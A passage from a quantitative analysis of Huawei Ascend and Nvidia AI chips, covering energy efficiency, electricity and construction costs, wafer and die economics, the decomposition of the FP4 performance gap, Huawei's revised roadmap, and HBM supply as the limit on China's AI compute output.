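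Newer chips won't improve Horinger's efficiency on this measure. Epoch AI projects that a fifth building, with about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs, will open in early 2028 and add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 MW. That is about 270 per megawatt, because the 950DT does 1 PFLOPS in FP8 while the 910C does 1.5 in 8-bit integers. The measure doesn't count FP4, in which the 950DT is twice as fast as in FP8, so it understates the new chip's inference performance.

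Epoch AI estimates the cost of every site at $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the hardware. Its estimates of $6.4 billion for Horinger and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 imply that Huawei's compute is 2.5 times as expensive, but that ratio reflects only the efficiency gap.

### The electricity bill

A year has 8,760 hours, so the yearly cost of electricity is

cost = power in kW × 8,760 × price per kWh

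An H100 is rated at 700 W. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, and an efficient cooling system adds about a tenth, for a total of 1.4 kW. At $0.08 per kWh, the electricity costs 1.4 × 8,760 × 0.08 = $981 a year. Doubling the energy per operation would add the same amount again each year, or 2.5% of the purchase price of a chip that costs about $40,000. That is a small penalty where power is plentiful, but at a site with a fixed power supply, doubling the energy per operation halves the number of operations the site can do.

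Newer chips need more power. A B300 rated at 1.2 kW needs 2.9 kW at the site. That electricity costs about $2,050 a year, or 5% of the chip's price.

An inefficient chip raises construction costs as well as electricity bills, because the operator has to build more capacity to power and cool it. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt includes $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and power equipment. At $12 per watt, the 2.1 kW of computing power for one B300 requires about $25,000 of construction. Spread over 15 years, that is roughly $1,700 a year, nearly as much as the electricity. Doubling the energy per operation would then add about $3,700 a year, or 9% of the chip's price. Construction in China is probably cheaper, but an estimate based only on electricity still leaves out a large part of the extra cost.

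The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Chinese provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity costs by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips. Halving a price of $0.08 per kWh would save 560 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.04 = $196,000 a year on a CloudMatrix. Its 384 accelerators would cost about $10 million at the price implied by Blablová and Rahman's figures, so the subsidy is worth about 2% of their cost each year.

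Electricity looked much more important in 2020, when *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET, found that the electricity to run a 7 or 5 nm chip costs more within two years than the chip cost to make. Their model used the foundry's price for the silicon, a few hundred dollars, rather than the tens of thousands that a buyer now pays for a finished accelerator. That makes it more useful for a government that wants to know what a chip costs the country to make. For a buyer, the relevant figure is the sale price, and at that price the electricity takes decades to cost as much as the chip.

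### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

Denser processes have made each transistor only slightly cheaper, because wafer prices have risen almost as fast as density. Khan and Mann estimated that TSMC charged $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer and $16,988 for a 5 nm one. Press reports in 2025 put a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000. These figures are rough, since TSMC publishes no price list and large customers negotiate, and they come from different years.

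A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm². Dividing its price by that area and by the process's peak density gives the cost of a transistor, before any waste or defects:

| Process | Price per wafer | Peak density (MTr/mm²) | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | $9,346 | 90.6 | $1.46 |
| N5 | $16,988 | 137.6 | $1.75 |
| N3E | about $20,000 | 215 | $1.32 |
| N2P | about $30,000 | about 258 | $1.65 |

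The cost has stayed between about $1.30 and $1.75 over four generations, so a new node's financial value comes mostly from lower energy use and from fitting more into one package.

The cost per transistor on N5 depends heavily on the density gain assumed. Khan and Mann priced the same large chip at $233 on 7 nm and $238 on 5 nm. Those prices imply 40 chips per wafer on 7 nm and 71 on 5 nm, a density gain of 1.78, which is close to TSMC's advertised figure. With the gain of 1.52 that Angstronomics measured, transistors are about 20% more expensive on 5 nm than on 7 nm.

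Wafers are a small part of an accelerator's price. A 5 nm wafer has room for about 87 dies the size of the H100's, ignoring waste at the edge. If 44% work, each good die costs about $440, or 1% of the finished chip's price. Most of the price covers memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit.

Even very poor yields add little to an accelerator's cost. At 0.3 defects per cm², a wafer yields about 14 good dies of the size used in Huawei's 910C. If SMIC charged what TSMC did for a 7 nm wafer, each good die would cost about $650. The two in a 910C would then cost $1,300, or 5% of its price of about $26,000. Defects hurt Huawei mainly by reducing the number of chips it can make.

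### Short of power, chips or money

An operator's output is the smallest of three quantities:

output = min(site power ÷ energy per operation, number of chips × speed per chip, budget ÷ cost per operation)

When power is the limit, a gap in efficiency becomes an equal gap in output. A site with 100 MW for its racks could run about 730 NVL72s with a combined FP16 peak of 131 EFLOPS, or about 179 CloudMatrix systems with 54 EFLOPS. Some American operators are close to being limited by power. Colossus 2 runs partly on gas turbines that its owner installed across the state border in Mississippi to get power sooner. *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm* (Yu, 2026) describes power equipment as the limiting factor for SpaceX's expansion.

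When chip supply is the limit, the site has power to spare and energy per operation affects only the electricity bill. CloudMatrix hardware draws 336 kW to do the work of one NVL72, which draws 137 kW. The extra 199 kW costs about $140,000 a year at $0.08 per kWh, or about 5% of the price of 72 GPUs at $40,000 each.

When money is the limit, the price of the chip usually matters more than the cost of electricity. Blablová and Rahman estimate that the B200 gives 64 GFLOPS (billions of operations a second) of FP16 per dollar and the 910C gives 29, a ratio of 2.2. Including five years of electricity at $0.08 per kWh raises the ratio only to 2.3. If the Chinese operator paid nothing for power and the American one still paid $0.08, the ratio would be 1.8, so free electricity would offset less than half of Huawei's disadvantage per dollar.

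The strongest case that cheap power makes up for an older process is that China has plenty of electricity, so it can accept a less efficient chip. Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that China is limited by silicon, not power, and call Huawei's power disadvantage "relevant but not a limiting factor in China". They note that since about 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the whole US grid has. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, also see the growth in China's power supply as a way to narrow the AI gap.

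Cheap power does not make up for a shortage of chips, though. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that a shortage of HBM, not of logic dies, would limit Huawei's output. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the shortage will get worse as Chinese demand for compute grows.

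An operator with spare power can get somewhat more performance from each chip by raising its voltage and clock rate, but power use rises faster than speed. If power rises with speed to an exponent of 2.7, running 10% faster takes 29% more power, and the chip soon reaches the limits of its cooling. Raising them doesn't speed up decode, which is limited by memory.

The two arguments are compatible. Cheap power removes most of the penalty for using more energy per operation, but it does not make up for each chip's lower speed, which is also partly due to the older process. While chips are scarce, the lower speed is the more serious handicap.

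The balance could change if China learns to make enough chips while American sites run short of power. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thought there was a serious chance of this after 2030, partly because China might have its own EUV machines by then. The energy gap would then matter less to China than to its rivals, since each American site would have to get as much as possible from a fixed supply of electricity.

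## Worked case: Huawei on SMIC's process against Nvidia on TSMC's

This case applies the whole method to Nvidia's B300, which TSMC makes on a 4 nm process, and Huawei's Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on N+3. Both chips calculate in FP4, and in that format the B300 peaks at 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. The ratio is the same for Huawei's 950PR and 950DT because they use the same compute dies.

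### Dividing the FP4 gap

Nvidia uses two dies of at least 800 mm² each and Huawei uses two of about 400 mm², so silicon area accounts for a factor of 2. On the Bohr metric, transistor density is 137.6 MTr/mm² for TSMC's 5 nm family, which includes the B300's process, and 113.4 MTr/mm² for SMIC's N+3, which accounts for a further factor of 1.21. Dividing 6.75 by both factors leaves a factor of 2.8 that area and density don't explain.

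| Step | B300 | Ascend 950 | Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic area | about 1,600 mm² | about 800 mm² | 2.0 | 36% |
| Density of the process | 137.6 MTr/mm² | 113.4 MTr/mm² | 1.21 | 10% |
| Arithmetic design, clock and power | | | 2.8 | 54% |
| FP4 speed | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75 | 100% |

The shares are calculated logarithmically, as they were for Nvidia's own progress. If Nvidia's dies filled the whole reticle, the area factor would be 2.1 and the remaining factor would be 2.6.

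The density step compares the two processes' peak densities because Epoch AI gives no transistor count for the Ascend 950. If Huawei fills N+3 to 71% of its peak density, the share Nvidia reached in the H100, the Ascend's two dies hold about 64 billion transistors, against 208 billion in Blackwell. Nvidia would then get 2.1 times as much FP4 arithmetic from each transistor. Part of Nvidia's advantage in transistor count would come from design, because Blackwell's layout is unusually dense.

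Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's N3P (224 MTr/mm²), which Nvidia uses for Rubin, is about twice as dense as SMIC's N+3. The easiest mistake here is to use that ratio in the B300's column, which would raise the density share from 10% to 36%.

### The smaller gaps in FP8 and memory bandwidth

The B300 has about the same FP16 peak as the B200, 2.25 PFLOPS. Nvidia's matrix units run twice as fast in FP8, so the B300's FP8 peak should be about 4.5 PFLOPS, compared with 1 PFLOPS for the Ascend 950.

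| B300 against Ascend 950DT | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Gap | Left after area and density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75 | 2.8 |
| FP8 | about 4.5 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2.0 | 1.0, after area alone |

Going from FP8 to FP4 triples the B300's speed but only doubles the Ascend's. This difference comes from the choice of which arithmetic units to build, and it accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the FP4 gap. That leaves a factor of only 1.9 for core design, clock and power.

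The B300 and the 950DT both have 5 GB/s of memory bandwidth per square millimetre of logic, so Nvidia's twofold lead in decode matches its lead in logic area and does not depend on transistor density. The 950PR has only 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a fifth of the B300's. Before accounting for software, the B300 should run real programs between 2 and 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT, depending on how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it reads.

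### Performance per watt

Speed also equals power multiplied by work per joule, so the same 6.75 can be split into a ratio of power and a ratio of work per joule. The B300 is rated at about 1,200 W, so it does 11.3 TFLOPS of FP4 per watt. Epoch AI gives no rated power for the Ascend 950, so the split requires assuming one.

Huawei's previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, draws 700 W and has about 1,330 mm² of logic. At the same power per square millimetre, the 950 would draw about 420 W. If Huawei ran the 950's smaller dies faster, the package might still draw 700 W.

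| Assumed power of the Ascend 950 | FP4 per watt | B300's lead in FP4 per watt | B300's lead in FP8 per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 W | 4.8 TFLOPS | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 700 W | 2.9 TFLOPS | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Nvidia is ahead on either assumption. To match the B300 in FP4, the Ascend would have to run at its peak on 178 W.

The process's share of this lead is much harder to estimate, because SMIC publishes no power figures for N+3. TSMC's claims imply that N4P is 1.22 to 1.28 times as efficient as N5 and 1.74 to 1.83 times as efficient as N7. N+3 lies between N5 and N7 in density. If it also lies between them in efficiency, the process gives Nvidia an efficiency advantage of 1.2 to 1.8 times. The top of that range would explain the whole FP8 lead at 420 W, but less than half of the FP4 lead at 700 W. The range is too wide to be much use to a planner, and only a measurement would narrow it.

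Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of the phone chip found continued progress in density but a significant efficiency gap against its global peers. Those peers probably include chips made on TSMC's 3 nm processes, so the gap with Nvidia's Blackwell, which uses an older TSMC process, should be smaller.

Multiplying the 1.8 by the density factor of 1.21 would be wrong, because the 1.8 applies per unit of power and the 1.21 per unit of area, and a chip's speed is limited by one or the other.

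### Small dies as an effect of the process

The process directly accounts for a factor of only 1.21 in the gap of 6.75, but it may also explain much of the difference in die area. If Huawei went from the 910C's 665 mm² dies to 400 mm² to improve yield, as Epoch AI thinks, SMIC's immature process reduced die area by a factor of 665/400 = 1.66, which is more than Huawei lost through density.

| What counts as the effect of the process | Factor | Share of the FP4 gap |
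|---|---|---|
| Density only | 1.21 | 10% |
| Density, and dies that would otherwise have stayed at 665 mm² | 2.0 | 37% |
| Density, and dies that would otherwise have matched Nvidia's | 2.4 | 46% |

The yield motive is an inference, but a rough wafer count supports it against the fair objection that Huawei is short of memory, not logic, and so could tolerate more bad dies. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the year includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, or 2.14 million dies. At the 0.3 defects per cm² assumed earlier, a wafer yields about 53 good 400 mm² dies, so Huawei needs about 3,400 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's capacity. With 800 mm² dies, a wafer yields only 8 good ones, and the same number of dies would take 22,000 wafers a month, or 37%.

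Large dies would have put Huawei in serious competition for capacity with SMIC's other customers and with Huawei's own phone business. Both counts leave out waste at the wafer's edge and the dies that Huawei can save by switching off a faulty core. N+3 is also only part of SMIC's capacity.

Part of this indirect disadvantage could disappear without a new node. If SMIC halved its defect density to 0.15 per cm², an 800 mm² die would yield as well as a 400 mm² die does at 0.3. A better estimate would therefore separate the effect of a process's maturity from that of its dimensions. The two are linked because SMIC needs extra patterning steps to print small features, and those steps add defects, but experience can still reduce them.

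### The Ascend 910C's TSMC dies

The 910C may be a poor guide to SMIC's process because TSMC may have made its dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US export controls in 2024 and bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a company called Sophgo. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. The two figures are consistent, since $500 million buys 53,500 wafers at $9,346 each, which would give 2.9 million good dies of 665 mm² if 51% worked.

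That was enough for all of Huawei's output for two years. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 units in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be the two-die 910C. These units need about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages fail. But Huawei also used dies from SMIC, so two 910Cs can contain silicon from different foundries.

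The efficiency gap of 1.9 times between the 910C and Blackwell fits TSMC's claims for N7 and N4P, but for 910Cs with TSMC dies, the comparison is between two TSMC processes and doesn't measure SMIC's. Progress from the 910C to the 950 is equally hard to judge. Eight-bit speed fell from 1.5 to 1 PFLOPS, but logic area fell by 40%, so speed per square millimetre rose by about 11%. Huawei also used some of the new silicon to support FP4 and make programming easier.

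Third, Huawei's volume came partly from a stockpile in 2025, when it made about 800,000 chips, and the same is true of its 2026 total. The memory was foreign too, as a teardown of the 910C found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Epoch AI's forecast for each chip

Epoch AI's September 2026 study projects that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has half the FP8 speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Under Huawei's original plan, its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024 would be the Ascend 970, in late 2028.

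The forecast assumes that China does not produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so SMIC cannot make anything denser than a 5 nm equivalent before then. It also assumes that TSMC brings A16 into production by 2028 and A14 by 2029, which keeps its transistor density at about twice SMIC's throughout.

The study puts the gap at 17.5 times by 2027, based on 35 PFLOPS in FP4 for Rubin and 2 for the Ascend 950. Rubin's dies are about the same size as Blackwell's, so area again explains a factor of 2. Density explains a factor of 1.98, or 24% of the gap, leaving a factor of 4.4 for design, clock and power. Nvidia's move to a new node more than doubled the share of the gap that comes directly from the process.

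A lag in years and a ratio of speeds can change at different rates. Nvidia's FP8 speed rose from about 2 PFLOPS with the H100 to 17.5 with Rubin in four years, or 72% a year. At that rate, a three-year lag means a fivefold gap in speed, and a four-year lag means a gap of nearly nine times. The gap in 2026 is wider than nine times because Huawei has not quite reached the H100's speed.

### Huawei's revised roadmap

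Huawei has a reasonable answer to the 17.5 figure. Eric Xu, then one of the company's rotating chairmen, presented the first version of its Ascend roadmap in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* tabulates the targets.

| Chip | Original date | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4 TB/s |
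| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin, for comparison | 2026 | 17.5 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 22 TB/s |

In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two versions and brought both forward. According to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, the 960DT should now arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. The 970 is still due in 2028 and a 980 in 2029. Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, links the earlier date to Huawei's wider effort to connect and cluster its chips.

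The change in FP4 speed matters more than the dates. According to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, the 960PR will have double the FP4 speed implied by Huawei's first plan, which would be about 8 PFLOPS. Shilov's figure for the planned cluster roughly agrees, at 120 EFLOPS for 15,488 chips, or 7.7 PFLOPS per chip.

If Huawei delivers on schedule, the 960DT, at 4 PFLOPS, would cut the 17.5-fold FP4 gap to 8.8 early in 2027, and the 960PR would cut it to 4.4 by the autumn. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on N+3, like the 950, so none of that fourfold gain in FP4 would come from a better process. This is good evidence that Huawei could already have closed much of the factor of 2.8 left over in the B300 comparison. The node would also account for a larger share of the remaining FP4 gap, with Rubin's density advantage of 1.98 making up 46% of it against the 960PR.

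Somala and Bye (2026) account for the new plan in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary for Epoch AI written a week after the announcement. They put the target at 7 times the performance over two generations, up from 4 times in the original plan, and attribute much of the increase to low-precision formats. If the new target refers to FP4 performance, the 970 would reach about 14 PFLOPS in 2028, roughly the B300's speed, three years after the B300. They still expect Huawei to be around four years behind in 2030, and when they consider whether it can close the gap, they conclude "almost certainly not".

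Both views can be right because they compare the chips in different number formats. If the 960's FP8 speed stays at the planned 2 PFLOPS, Rubin will be 8.8 times as fast in FP8, even if it is only 4.4 times as fast in FP4. An operator whose models run well in FP4 should expect much more from the 960PR than one who trains in FP8.

Roadmap figures also tend to be upper limits. Huawei's first product with the 950PR, the Atlas 350 card, reaches 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 instead of the planned 2, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). The B300's FP4 speed is 8.7 times the card's. Huawei may have disabled some cores or lowered the clock to fit the card's power limit. If Huawei built the 960PR with twice as much silicon, part of its gain in FP4 speed would come with a proportional increase in each package's power and cost.

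### Claims against the H20 and H200

Chinese makers usually compare their chips with older Nvidia products, often ones that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. Huawei advertises the Atlas 350 as 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, an H100-generation chip built to meet American export limits. That generation has no FP4 units, so part of Huawei's lead in a comparison of FP4 speeds comes from the number format.

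Iluvatar CoreX, another Chinese designer, says its own results show the Tiangai 300 beating the H200 on selected metrics (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026). The H200 is an H100 with faster memory, so a chip that matches its arithmetic speed has reached Nvidia's 2022 level. Biren's BR100 had about the same peak FP16 speed as the H100 on paper in 2022, so a peak figure is weak evidence of recent progress.

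Whether the Ascend 950DT matches the H200 can depend on the metric. The Ascend has half the H200's FP8 speed and 0.83 times its memory bandwidth. Its FP4 speed equals the H200's FP8 speed, so one could fairly call the two equal on a model that tolerates FP4, or call the Ascend half as fast by comparing both at FP8. A claim to match the H200 needs to include at least the number format, the model and the speed per user, as well as the power if it is used to draw conclusions about the process.

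Epoch AI expects Huawei's Chinese rivals Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba to take a growing share of China's HBM. As long as HBM supply limits chip production, a better chip from one of them mostly moves output from one Chinese company to another.

### Why memory limits output until about 2028

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million GPUs. It converts both to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's FP8 speed by the H100's (or, for the 910C, its FP16 speed). Huawei's output depends on four supplies of memory:

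| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

The total is about 880,000, against 23 million for Nvidia, a ratio of 26. Nvidia makes four times as many chips, and each is on average 6.6 times as fast in FP8. The 6.6 is an average over Nvidia's whole mix, including Rubin, so its closeness to the B300's FP4 lead of 6.75 is a coincidence.

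Nearly two-fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026 depends on foreign memory stockpiled in earlier years. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

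To see what Huawei could sustain, the model then leaves out everything except Chinese HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, goes from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei gets 75% of the output at first and 65% by 2028, plus all the HBM from XMC, a smaller maker. A wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. The result is a gap with Nvidia of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028, which Epoch AI divides in two:

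| Nvidia's lead over Huawei on Chinese HBM alone | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute for each GB of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | about 200 | about 100 |
| Share of the gap due to HBM supply (logarithmic) | 81% | 52% |

The process affects the gap only through the second row, apart from its effect on yield. If SMIC could make N3P tomorrow and Huawei put twice as many transistors beside each GB of memory, the 2026 gap would fall from a factor of 200 to about 100. If Huawei instead had Nvidia's supply of HBM and kept its present chips, it would be 2.7 times behind, provided SMIC could supply the dies.

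Patel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in September 2025. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for all its logic dies, but 300,000 without foreign HBM. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography tools. However, they underestimated slower memory as a way around the HBM shortage. They considered it unsuitable for serving leading models at scale, but Huawei then designed the 950PR, a chip for prefill, around it.

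The finding that logic does not limit output holds only for the chips Huawei makes. Their small dies and low compute per GB of memory keep SMIC's wafers from running short. A Huawei chip would need 4.5 times the silicon of the Ascend 950 to match the B300's FP8 speed.

Measured by memory bandwidth, and still counting only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, while its share of arithmetic stays around 1%. Huawei is therefore catching up faster for decode than in H100-equivalents, though from a very low base.

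The model's inputs are uncertain, some much more than others. Two timing assumptions, the five-month delay and the reading of CXMT's figures as year-end rates, together cut Huawei's modeled domestic output in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, the gap would be about 50 times instead of 200. Epoch AI infers smuggling from jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result speculative. But even if smuggled HBM were ten times Chinese supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

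In the study's rough scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. The estimate assumes a speed and memory size for the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications. If packaging or logic becomes the limit first, all of these figures for Huawei are too high.

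The shift toward the chips themselves by 2028 also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, its main product for that year, a decision that has little to do with transistors. In the model, Rubin Ultra has 38 PFLOPS in FP4 and 256 GB of memory, but reports of its memory range from 192 GB to 1 TB. Compared with an Ascend 960 with 4 PFLOPS and 288 GB, Rubin Ultra would have 14 times as much FP4 compute per GB if it had 192 GB and 2.7 times as much if it had 1 TB, on the same process in both cases.
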